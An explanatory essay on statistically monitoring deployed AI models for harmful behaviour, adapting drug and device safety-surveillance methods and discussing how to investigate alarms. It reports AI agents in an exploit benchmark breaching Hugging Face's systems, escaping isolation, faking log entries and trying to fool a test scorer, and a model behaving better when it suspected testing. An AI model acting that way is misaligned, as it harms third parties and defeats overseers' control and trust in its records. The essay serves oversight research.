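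False alarms limit how small a change the alarm count can reveal. Take the earlier example of 10 million sessions, 1,000 of them harmful, with Reflection AI's probe at its 5% setting on ordinary coding traffic. The probe would raise about 57,000 alarms, 941 of them true. If the number of harmful sessions doubled, there would be 941 more alarms. Chance alone typically makes two such periods differ by about 340 alarms, the square root of their combined total, so the rise would be 2.8 times the typical chance difference. At the 1% setting it would be 5.6 times, because there would be far fewer false alarms. The stricter 1% setting is therefore better for detecting this trend, even though it catches fewer harmful sessions.

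These figures hold only if alarms are independent, and alarms often are not. One customer who runs the same agent task 300 times can trigger 300 alarms for a single reason. A developer should also count the accounts and distinct tasks that produced the alarms.

### Comparing types of alarm

Drug regulators often don't know how many people take a drug, so they use the proportional reporting ratio, which can be calculated from the reports alone. It compares the share of one kind of event among a product's reports with its share among the reports for other products. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the ratio on the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions.

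An AI developer could compare a new model version with the previous one in the same way. Suppose the developer sorts its alarms by type, and one type covers sessions in which the model may have falsely claimed to have tested its code:

| | This type | Other types | All alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Previous version | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The ratio is (30 / 1,000) / (100 / 10,000) = 3% / 1% = 3.

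The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts are from what they would be if both versions had the same share. Altogether, 130 of the 11,000 alarms are of this type, so the new version should have had about 12 instead of 30. If a, b, c and d are the four counts in the first two columns, read row by row, and N is their total, then

chi-squared = N × (ad − bc)² / ((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))
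= 11,000 × (297,000 − 97,000)² / (1,000 × 10,000 × 130 × 10,870) ≈ 31

Chance alone produces a value above 4 about one time in twenty, and a value of 31 less than once in a million. Some analysts use a slightly more cautious formula, which gives about 29 here. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression*, a study of a dangerous drug reaction, uses that formula.

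Evans and his co-authors counted a drug and reaction pair as a signal if it had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. This is now a common screening rule, and the example meets it easily. They applied it to 15 new drugs with many reports and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about and 13% probably came from the disease under treatment. The remaining 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation.

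The method can mislead because it ignores how much people use the product. Suppose the new version's 1,000 alarms came from 5 million sessions and the previous version's 10,000 from 10 million. Alarms about false testing claims then fell from 10 to 6 per million sessions. The ratio is 3 only because the other types fell much further, from 990 to 194 per million. The method can also miss a real increase, which is more dangerous. If an update triples the rate of every type of alarm, all the shares stay the same, every ratio is 1, and the rule flags nothing.

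*Signal Detection Using Change Point Analysis to Identify Safety Signals* (Takahashi, Yokoi and colleagues, 2026) describes two further difficulties with devices. Manufacturers modify them often, and some malfunctions occur in only one kind of device, so the comparison group has no cases and the calculation fails. A developer would have the same problem with a type of alarm that the previous version of its model never set off.

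### What a count of sessions adds

Takahashi and colleagues followed one kind of device over time, which avoided comparisons between products. They studied reports to Japan's regulator about aortic stent grafts, tubes that surgeons place inside a weakened aorta, and counted endoleaks, in which blood leaks around the graft. They kept a running total of how far each month's count was above or below the average, then shuffled the months 1,000 times to see how often chance produced as large a swing in the total.

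The method located a change in April 2015, when the average rose from 39 to 84 endoleaks a month. The regulator issued an alert in July 2017. Takahashi and colleagues warn against concluding that the statistical method was faster than the regulator, since the alert came after expert review and administrative steps. Someone running the analysis month by month would also have had to wait until April 2016 for a credible result. Before that, the method had reported a change in the fourth month of data with over 90% confidence, but the confidence fell to 0% a month later.

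We can't tell from the reports alone whether the grafts leaked more often or surgeons implanted more of them. A developer's session logs avoid this problem because they show the total number of sessions. In the rise from 50 to 400 alarms per million sessions, the difference is 350, while chance would typically produce a difference of about 21, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

A longer session, however, gives the probe more chances to raise an alarm, so sessions are not always the right unit. If agent tasks become twice as long, alarms per session may rise while alarms per million tokens stay the same, so the developer needs both rates.

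### Testing as alarms arrive

A company that waits a year before comparing alarm rates will learn about a fault too late, but checking often makes false signals more likely. If it runs an ordinary test every week with a 5% chance of a false signal each time, and nothing changes all year, the chance of at least one false signal is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

A sequential test is designed for repeated checking. Let E be the number of alarms expected so far at the old rate, and k the number observed. If alarms are independent, they follow the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The test compares how probable k alarms would be if the rate had doubled with how probable they would be if it had not changed:

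(e^(−2E) × (2E)^k / k!) / (e^(−E) × E^k / k!) = 2^k × e^(−E)

Taking the logarithm gives a simple running score:

log-likelihood ratio = k ln 2 − E

Every alarm adds about 0.69 to the score, and every expected alarm subtracts 1. The developer then chooses its error rates. With a 1% chance of a false signal and a 10% chance of missing a real doubling, the limits are

upper limit = ln(0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 4.5
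lower limit = ln(0.10 / 0.99) ≈ −2.3

Suppose the old rate predicts 10 alarms by now. With 21 alarms, the score is 14.56 − 10 = 4.56, which crosses the upper limit and produces a signal. With 11 or fewer, the score is below the lower limit, and the developer concludes that the rate has not doubled. With 12 to 20, the score is between the limits (20 alarms give 3.86), and the developer keeps counting.

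The test detects large increases quickly. If the rate rose from 50 alarms per million to 400, the score would typically cross the upper limit after about 20,000 sessions, which is a little over three hours at a million sessions a week. Detecting a doubling to 100 per million would take about a day and a half on average.

If the rate rises by less than about 44%, the score tends to fall, so the test will usually reject the hypothesis that the rate has doubled. That result is correct, but a 30% rise in a severe harm might still matter.

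The 1% error rate also applies to each test, not each year. With 50 alarms a week and no real change, a test would typically end after about seven expected alarms and start again, giving about 360 tests and as many as three or four false signals a year. Lowering the error rate to 0.01% would raise the upper limit to 9.1 and nearly eliminate false signals, but detecting a doubling of the alarm rate would take about twice as long.

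If the developer compares each week's alarm rate with a fixed reference period, it can detect a steady rise that it could miss by comparing each week only with the one before. A rise of 5% a week, for example, multiplies the rate by more than 12 in a year.

Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, tried a version of the sequential test that takes each patient's risk into account. It ran inside DELTA, a set of surveillance programs for clinical data, and looked for hospitals with twice the expected odds of death after heart bypass surgery. A patient with a 2% predicted risk adds 0.97 to the score by dying and subtracts 0.03 by surviving. For a patient with a 30% risk, the figures are 0.62 and 0.38. A hospital that accepts very sick patients therefore doesn't build up a high score merely because some of them die. (These scores are on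 a different scale from the one above, because the formula divides everything by ln 2.)

In data on 23,020 operations in Massachusetts, the test found all five cases in which the state had judged a hospital's yearly death rate too high, and it raised one false alert. The state's first public finding against one of those hospitals came at least two years after the operations. However, Matheny and colleagues used old data. The state's judgement was also statistical, so the comparison measures agreement between two statistical methods.

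### Mynx, hips and knees

*Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (Resnic, Majithia and colleagues, 2017) later used DELTA to monitor Mynx, a device that seals the hole in the leg artery after a heart procedure. The study followed 73,124 patients in a national registry, a database that records procedures whether or not anything goes wrong. Vascular complications, mostly bleeding, occurred in 1.2% of Mynx patients and 0.8% of similar patients with other closure devices. The first alerts came within 12 months, and a second sample of 48,992 patients confirmed them.

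No single hospital could have noticed the higher complication rate. One that used Mynx on 200 patients a year would expect two or three complications instead of one or two, and each would look like an ordinary risk of the procedure. But doctors already suspected the device before DELTA detected the problem.

In *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, Majithia, Matheny and colleagues describe how the system made the comparison fair. Every quarter, it estimated each patient's probability of receiving Mynx from 15 characteristics, such as age, diabetes and kidney function. It then paired each Mynx patient with someone who had almost the same probability but received another device. An alert required a statistically significant difference, after a correction for the repeated quarterly checks. The registry did not record exactly where doctors had punctured the artery, so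 some of the difference could have another cause.

When the researchers added 18 months of earlier records, the alert came a year sooner. Doctors implanted almost 25,000 Mynx devices during that year. Majithia and colleagues estimate that a recall at the first alert might have avoided 952 to 1,035 complications. That estimate looks too high, because the difference between the devices amounts to only about 520 complications even across all 109,857 Mynx patients in the study. The estimate probably includes some complications that patients would also have had with another device.

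Registries are also the most productive source of safety signals for artificial joints. Ren, Hoogervorst and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency of safety signals from scientific reports, manufactures, registers, and other sources*, searched for published signals for 30 randomly chosen hip and knee implants. They found signals for 21 of them. Registries had published signals for 18, research papers for 8, regulators' websites (in safety notices) for 7, and manufacturers' websites for none. No source was consistently first.

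A flagged implant may not be defective. Registries use different criteria, and surgeons may choose some implants for more difficult patients. Of the 12 registry signals about hips, 10 concerned a particular combination of cup and stem. One cup had poor results only when surgeons paired it with one cemented stem, which suggests the problem was the pairing or the stem.

Language models are similarly combined with each deployer's own instructions and tools, and a model that behaves well elsewhere may do badly with one company's database tool. An overall alarm rate could easily hide this, so the developer needs separate rates for different deployers, tools and versions.

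### Thousands of tests at once

Tracking rates separately requires many more tests. A developer that follows 50 types of alarm in each of 100 customer groups has 5,000 series to watch. If nothing has changed and each test has a 1% chance of a false signal, one round of testing will produce about 50 false signals.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of signals that are false. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics, adds it to the customary screening rule. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with

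0.05 × i / (number of tests)

The analyst finds the last position at which the p-value is no larger than this limit, and treats the result there and every result above it as signals. With 5,000 tests, the limit at position 80 is 0.0008. If that is the last position to qualify, the developer gets 80 signals, of which about four should be false on average.

This works for one batch of tests, but alarms keep arriving. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends newer methods that control the share of false signals while testing continues. With any such correction, a real problem in a small group takes longer to detect. For severe harms, a developer might reasonably put a few series on a separate list with a looser limit on false signals.

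### Changes in the users and in the monitor

A significant rise may still have nothing to do with the model. Suppose the deception probe often mistakes role-play for deception and raises an alarm in 1% of role-play sessions, but in only 40 per million of all others. Then a popular new storytelling app starts using the model:

| | Sessions, first week | Alarms | Sessions, second week | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
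| Role-play | 1,000 | 10 | 36,000 | 360 |
| All others | 999,000 | 40 | 964,000 | 39 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 399 |

A rise in role-play from 0.1% to 3.6% of sessions is alone enough to reproduce the jump from 50 to 400 alarms almost exactly, although the alarm rate within each group hasn't changed. The remedy is to calculate the expected number of alarms separately for each group, much as DELTA does for patients with different risks. The expected total for the second week is then 399, so 400 alarms are not unusual.

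The adjustment works only for differences that the developer has recorded. It can also hide a real problem if the developer sorts sessions by what the model wrote. If the new version had started to role-play without being asked, for example, the developer would wrongly attribute the extra alarms to the users. Sorting by what the users asked for avoids this.

Updates to the monitor can also look like changes in the model. The developer may retrain the probe, move its threshold or change the serving software so that it discards fewer readings. If the developer replaced the probe between the two weeks, it should run both versions on the same sessions for a few days. If the old probe still raises about 50 alarms per million while the new one raises 400, the rise comes from the new probe. The developer should also compare old and new versions of a language model that sorts alarms by type, because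 an update can move alarms from one type to another, and this alone can produce a high reporting ratio.

Where and when the rise appears helps to narrow down the cause:

| Pattern | What to check first |
|---|---|
| Only sessions on the new model version | The model's behaviour, and whether the probe still fits the model |
| Every version at the same moment | Changes to the monitor or the serving software |
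| One deployer's sessions | That deployer's users, instructions and tools |
| Every version, gradually | Changes in what people use the model for |

The first pattern is convincing only if the developer assigns sessions to the versions at random. Otherwise the customers who switch first may have the most unusual uses.

### The paclitaxel warning

The drug paclitaxel slows the growth of scar tissue. Manufacturers put it on balloons and stents that doctors use to open blocked leg arteries, to keep the arteries open longer. In December 2018, a combined analysis of 28 randomised trials linked these devices to a higher death rate. FDA warned doctors in January and March 2019 and then analysed the trials that manufacturers had run before approval. According to FDA's *Paclitaxel-Coated Balloons and Stents for Peripheral Arterial Disease*, patients with coated devices were 1.57 times as likely to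 have died within five years, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 2.13.

This was much better evidence than a rising alarm count, since it came from randomised trials and the outcome was death. Yet FDA urged caution. Its reasons, listed in the American College of Cardiology's *Paclitaxel-Coated Devices in PAD* (2023), included the small number of deaths, the mixing of dissimilar trials and the lack of any known way for the coating to kill patients. Gressler, Avila-Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Data sources and applied methods for paclitaxel safety signal discernment*, found 39 studies and data sources on the devices, but FDA's advisers had judged the evidence available in 2019 insufficient. That evidence lacked data on individual patients, causes of death, exact doses and patients who had dropped out of follow-up.

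Researchers also used DELTA to look for the effect. *Vascular Quality Initiative Surveillance of Femoropopliteal Artery Paclitaxel Devices* (Bertges, Eldrup-Jorgensen and Robbins, 2021) reports that 89.5% of patients with coated devices were alive after two years, compared with 86.7% of similar patients without them. This was reassuring but not decisive, because the suspected increase in deaths began only after two years.

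FDA reversed its position in July 2023. Manufacturers had traced more of the patients in the original trials, and the fuller data no longer showed the extra deaths. FDA's *Paclitaxel-Coated Devices to Treat Peripheral Arterial Disease Unlikely to Increase Risk* (2023) also cites five other studies that found no increase.

By then the warning had changed how doctors treated patients. Interventional News' *Study finds adverse outcomes after decreased use of paclitaxel-coated devices* reports on an analysis of US Medicare records by Kim and colleagues, in which the share of artery-opening procedures that used coated balloons alone fell from 24.9% before the warning to 17.9% in 2019. Patients treated between the warning and the COVID-19 pandemic had a higher death rate than those treated before the warning.

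The warning should not be blamed for those deaths. If the coating has no effect on survival, as the FDA concluded, giving it up should not have killed anyone. Major amputations also became less common over the same period. The more likely harm is that some patients needed another procedure sooner. That harm may have been modest, because in SWEDEPAD 1, a large Swedish trial, coated devices reduced repeat procedures only in the first year, according to the American College of Cardiology's *SWEDEPAD 1 and 2* (2025).

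It is also uncertain whether the signal was mistaken. SWEDEPAD 1 found no difference in deaths, but its sister trial, SWEDEPAD 2, which covered 1,136 patients with milder disease, found a 47% higher death rate over five years with coated devices (Nordanstig, James and colleagues, 2025, *Paclitaxel-coated versus uncoated devices for infrainguinal endovascular revascularisation*). Over the full follow-up, a median of about seven years, the difference was 18% and could easily be due to chance. By contrast, *State-of-the-Art Definitive Femoropopliteal Lesion Treatment* cites a study of 168,553 patients that found no increase in deaths for up to 6.3 years. That study was not randomised, but a 47% increase would have been hard to miss in so many patients. FDA's reversal still looks right on balance, though less secure than it did in 2023.

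An AI developer could randomly assign live traffic to two model versions and establish within days whether their alarm rates differ. But the developer would have no record of which sessions involved deception, whereas the paclitaxel researchers could eventually find out which patients had died.

### Surveillance plans for medical AI

Few makers of medical AI appear to have planned for any of this. Dolin and colleagues cite an earlier review that found only 9% of the AI health tools registered with FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. The figure counts only plans, so some companies may monitor their tools without having published one. Still, device regulation already covers these products, and it evidently has not been enough to make such plans routine.

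Dolin and colleagues propose two tests for these tools. One checks for a change in the data, such as older patients or a new scanner. The other checks whether the tool's accuracy has fallen by more than a preset amount, which requires knowing the correct answers. Those answers are often late, expensive or unavailable, even when the tool predicts a diagnosis that doctors can later confirm. The proposal leaves out language models because monitoring is still an unsolved problem for these simpler tools.

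## Investigating an alarm

A jump in the alarm rate shows that something has changed, and somebody has to find out what. The company with the 400 alarms would save the evidence, confirm the probe's readings, try to make the model repeat the behaviour, search for other cases, estimate the harm and look for the cause. Some of these steps can overlap or happen in a different order, but saving the evidence has to come first, because nobody can examine a deleted session.

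The fullest public record of such an investigation concerns OpenAI agents that broke into another company's computers in July 2026. Ordinary security tools, rather than probes, raised the alerts, but the work that followed was much the same.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Most of the agents used an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. About 5% used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on keeping the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

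Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. They talked on an improvised message board inside a service that supplied their software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts about 1,200 agents on the board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used login credentials left exposed on the internet, ran their own code inside Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories.

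OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, saved its storage and replaced it with a rebuilt version that had new restrictions. The tests resumed on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how much the agents were communicating. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

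Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. On 19 July, another security alert led OpenAI's staff to files that the agents had stored with a third company, including Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI got in touch again, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI understood what its models had done.

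OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of written reasoning, which had focused on internal coding work, to research runs like this one. It says the new system would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The alert would then have come by 10 July, about nine days before the one that led to the discovery. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it after it already understood the incident.

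An earlier alert would also have gone to an organisation that had already investigated two alerts and resumed or continued its tests. A new rule for responders may therefore matter more than the new monitor. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The run would probably have stopped if the company had applied that rule to the June alert.

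### What to keep, and for how long

An investigator must be able to replay a flagged session exactly as the model processed it. This requires the record of the model, probe and software settings made at the last update, and the model's weights, including any fine-tuning for the customer. The investigator also needs everything the model read, which includes the user's messages, the deployer's hidden instructions and whatever the tools returned. If an agent read a web page, the investigator needs a saved copy and not just a link, because the page may have changed since.

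The activations themselves take up far more space than the text. Suppose a long agent session has 100,000 tokens, each layer has 5,120 activations per token, as in Reflection AI's model, and each activation takes two bytes:

| Record of one session | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.4 megabytes |
| One probe score per token | 0.2 megabytes |
| Activations from one layer | 1 gigabyte |
| Activations from 60 layers | 61 gigabytes |

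Saving even one layer's activations for a million such sessions would take about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of new storage each week. Saving the text and the weights is usually better. Running the text through the same weights again reproduces the activations, apart from small differences in the arithmetic, and is faster than the original session because the model does not have to generate text. This method fails if the saved text is incomplete or wrong. A developer could guard against that by also saving one layer's activations for flagged sessions. For the 400 alarms, this would take about 400 gigabytes, which fits on one disk.

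METR found damaged records in the July case. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained false entries that agents had deliberately produced, though all the false entries METR found were small tests. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the 20th. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way but could not rule it out. A developer should therefore send session records, as they accumulate, to storage that the monitored model cannot reach.

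The same case suggests how long to keep records. An agent posted the first message on 12 May, 68 days before the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI has dated the first stray file to 20 April, 90 days before the alert. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it would have had nothing from before 19 June and could not have traced the behaviour back into training. Several months seems a reasonable minimum for a developer's internal agents, whose records seldom contain customers' secrets. Once an investigation opens, the developer should also stop deleting anything that might be relevant. METR, for example, received its largest set of transcripts almost four weeks after the alert, by which time it had written two drafts.

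*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that governments specify which data developers must preserve. Without such a rule, developers decide which evidence of their own failures to keep. The brief also notes that California officials put the breach below the state's threshold for mandatory reports.

### Confirming and repeating the behaviour

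The company with the 400 alarms can start by running the same probe on the saved sessions. If the new scores differ from the original scores, the serving software may be at fault. If they match, people have to read some of the sessions. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a similar routine for AI companies' own agents, in which one model flags suspicious transcripts and human reviewers judge them and choose a response.

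The readers can examine a random sample of the 400 alarms instead of all of them. At the old rate there would have been 50 alarms, so about 350 of the 400, or seven in eight, probably have a new cause. A sample of 20 should contain 17 or 18 of these. If the number of alarms had risen only from 50 to 60, a sample of 20 would contain about three with a new cause, and the readers could easily miss what those three had in common.

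Next, the company can start the model from the same prompt and see whether it does the same thing again. The output is partly random, so one attempt proves little. If a behaviour appears in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 runs is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

The company can then narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the alarms stop when it removes a request to play a character, the probe is probably reacting to role-play. If they stop when it runs the same prompt on last month's model, the update is more likely the cause, although the probe may simply fit the old model's activations better.

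An agent's session is harder to repeat because it depends on the agent's surroundings. It would be hard to recreate 1,200 agents responding to one another's messages. OpenAI built a more limited test, which measures how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and software that customers get could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of its original level. OpenAI does not say which model it tested. The result suggests that the stripped-down test conditions contributed a lot to the behaviour, but it can't show how the experimental model would have behaved with customers.

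### Six days on site

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They also received the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw written reasoning.

METR at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search misses agents that used the board but did not attack anyone, so it can't show what share of the board's users took part in the intrusion. After METR raised the problem in its drafts, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the main board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. To check how complete this collection was, METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that its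 transcripts covered well over 95% of the agents' activity there, measured by who wrote the messages. The company with the 400 alarms could similarly draw 100 user complaints about false answers at random. If the probe had flagged only five of those sessions, the 400 alarms would clearly be a small part of the problem.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. METR reports that the model often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a misleading description. The first GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first may have overstated the matter, because other agents had approved the change. METR found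 no evidence that its reviewers lied, but it could not be sure of noticing if they had. A model from another developer might have excused the agents less readily, but OpenAI would then have had to send its transcripts outside the company or run a competitor's model internally.

The outside review corrected at least one point of interpretation. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, lists stealing solutions as one of the less common reasons. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer, whereas removing impossible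 tasks might.

The severity of the incident remains partly unknown. Investigators can establish what the agents took, but they also have to judge a near miss by what could have happened. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and METR had no way to test this on the model that did most of the damage.

### Reading the model's internals afterwards

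Neither investigation appears to have examined activations. METR worked from transcripts and messages, and OpenAI describes reviews of written reasoning, actions and outputs. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither METR's report nor OpenAI's. METR also could not question the experimental model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either.

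OpenAI still has the weights in restricted storage. In principle, an investigator could run the saved transcripts through the model on an isolated computer and record its activations without letting it take any action. Restricting access to a model that has just broken into another company is sensible, but the developer also needs to give investigators a controlled way to study it.

It is unclear how much the activations would have added. The agents explained themselves so freely in writing that most questions about their motives could be answered from the transcripts. But the transcripts don't show, for example, whether the agents treated requests from other agents as instructions. An investigator could train a probe to separate users' instructions from other text and see which group the requests resembled. Even if the result were clear, the investigator would have to check whether the probe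 still worked under changed conditions, as with any probe.

Anthropic has published more forensic work on internals, based on misbehaviour it found in training and testing. Its researchers confirmed why Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian by finding the faulty training examples, but they had no independent evidence against which to check the suggested motive for the early Mythos model's false line about macros.

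Henry describes an earlier test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then changed the model's activations to weaken that suspicion. Some of these changes raised misbehaviour to 8% or 9%, while random changes had no such effect. So the model's perfect score had depended partly on recognising the test. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and the experiment did not show that the model was hiding bad intentions. Even the altered model did no worse than its predecessor.

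In all these cases the researchers had the weights and could repeat the behaviour under controlled conditions. The July incident was much messier. It involved large models, complex environments, agents and long reasoning, and Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as writing in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with these. Henry, who builds probes, also concedes that they detect the presence of a concept, not an intention. For now, activations are more useful for suggesting where to investigate than for establishing what a model was trying to do.

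### Who should investigate

Outsiders could not have found the cause from the July transcripts, because finding it required access that only OpenAI had. OpenAI's researchers searched millions of training and test sessions and found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the experimental model. The training process had sometimes rewarded cheating. For example, one agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward for the copy.

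OpenAI also published facts that reflect badly on it, including its decision in June to let the run continue. Its conflict of interest shows more clearly in the limits it set for METR. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered, which left out the first message boards in May and the later compromise of its own systems. The agreed questions also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, how the behaviour arose in training and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI calls the breach an outlier caused by a rare combination of events, but several of its researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. METR had no mandate to determine which description was fairer.

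METR was not fully independent either. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the work, although METR could state whether anything important was missing. METR stands by its conclusions, but it admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its decisions while drafting. This problem will always arise when investigators depend on companies to invite them.

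Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, proposes placing outside evaluators inside developers before anything goes wrong. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July breach, which began much earlier in development. In this design, the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies the design to monitors. The first claim it gives evaluators to check is that monitors cover every setting in which the developer uses its models internally. An evaluator who checked that claim in June would have found that OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning didn't cover the ExploitGym runs, and could have reported the gap without waiting for an incident.

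In November 2026, OpenAI began a trial of the idea with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will be able to run intermediate versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of access it lacked in July.

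The interpretability company Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also considers the whole arrangement weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September, because OpenAI decides what access each assessment needs. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would exclude evaluators that have other significant business with the developer or whose payment depends on their findings. A company that sells interpretability tools to developers could struggle to meet the first condition.

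Developers have real reasons to limit access. Their training methods are valuable, and anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without safeguards. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) add that evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees their test questions could train a model to pass. In the July investigation, OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 raw excerpts of written reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the experimental model.

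These concerns are a better reason to control what information leaves the developer's site than to restrict what evaluators can see there. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that on-site evaluators can work under the developer's own security controls. It recommends continuous assessment, public reports at least quarterly and a clear route for raising urgent problems. Evaluators should have the same access as staff who do similar work.

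For most alarms, the developer should investigate alone, because it can start within minutes and the number of false alarms would overwhelm anyone else. For a serious incident, outsiders should choose the dates, search terms and questions. Evaluators who already work on site could make these choices on the first day, whereas METR reached its agreement with OpenAI ten days after the alert.

### Opening a user's session

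Privacy limits what even the developer's own staff may read. A probe reduces a session to one number, so someone who sees a deception score of 0.79 learns nothing about the user's illness or divorce. But the score cannot show whether the alarm was right, and somebody usually has to read the conversation to find out.

Most of the people whose sessions are opened will have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example with ordinary coding traffic, about one alarm in 60 was true at the looser threshold, so checking every alarm would mean opening about 59 harmless sessions for each harmful one. The developer can reduce the intrusion by having a language model read the session first and showing a person only the passage that raised the score, with names removed. This works best for misuse, where a short passage may be enough. But it may not be enough to identify deception, because a false answer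 may look deceptive only to someone who has read what the user asked 50 messages earlier.

How many sessions staff need to read also depends on the purpose of the check. To explain a sudden rise, they can read 20 of the 400 sessions, but to find and stop each harmful session, they have to check every alarm. A developer could reasonably allow sampling for any significant trend and reserve full checks for severe harms.

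Scores and activations need protection too. A high score for cyber misuse next to a customer's name is a damaging accusation, and it will usually be false. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders can turn saved activations into English descriptions of what the user and the model were discussing, so a developer that deletes a conversation but keeps its activations has not made the user anonymous.

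### Customers whose text is not kept

Some business customers, such as banks and hospitals, buy access on condition that the developer deletes their text as soon as the model has answered. A probe can still score these sessions while they run, and the developer can include the scores in its totals if the contract allows it. But if 120 of the 400 alarms came from such customers, the developer would have scores for those alarms but no text to read or replay.

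The company could study the other 280 sessions and assume that the cause was the same, but this is risky because a bank's agents may use tools and instructions that no other customer has. It could also compare alarm rates between customers with and without stored text. If the rate rose only for those without it, the company would at least know that the other sessions could not explain the rise. It could then write artificial sessions like those customers' and test the model on them.

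The developer could also have a language model check the alarm by reading the session while it is still in memory and saving a short verdict, such as "role-play" or "false claim about a test result", before the session is deleted. Nobody could check the verdict later, so the developer would first have to measure the model's accuracy on sessions from customers who allow storage. A contract could also let the developer keep flagged sessions for a limited time when the suspected harm is severe, but because so many alarms are false, the developer would keep a lot of harmless text from the customers who care most about secrecy.

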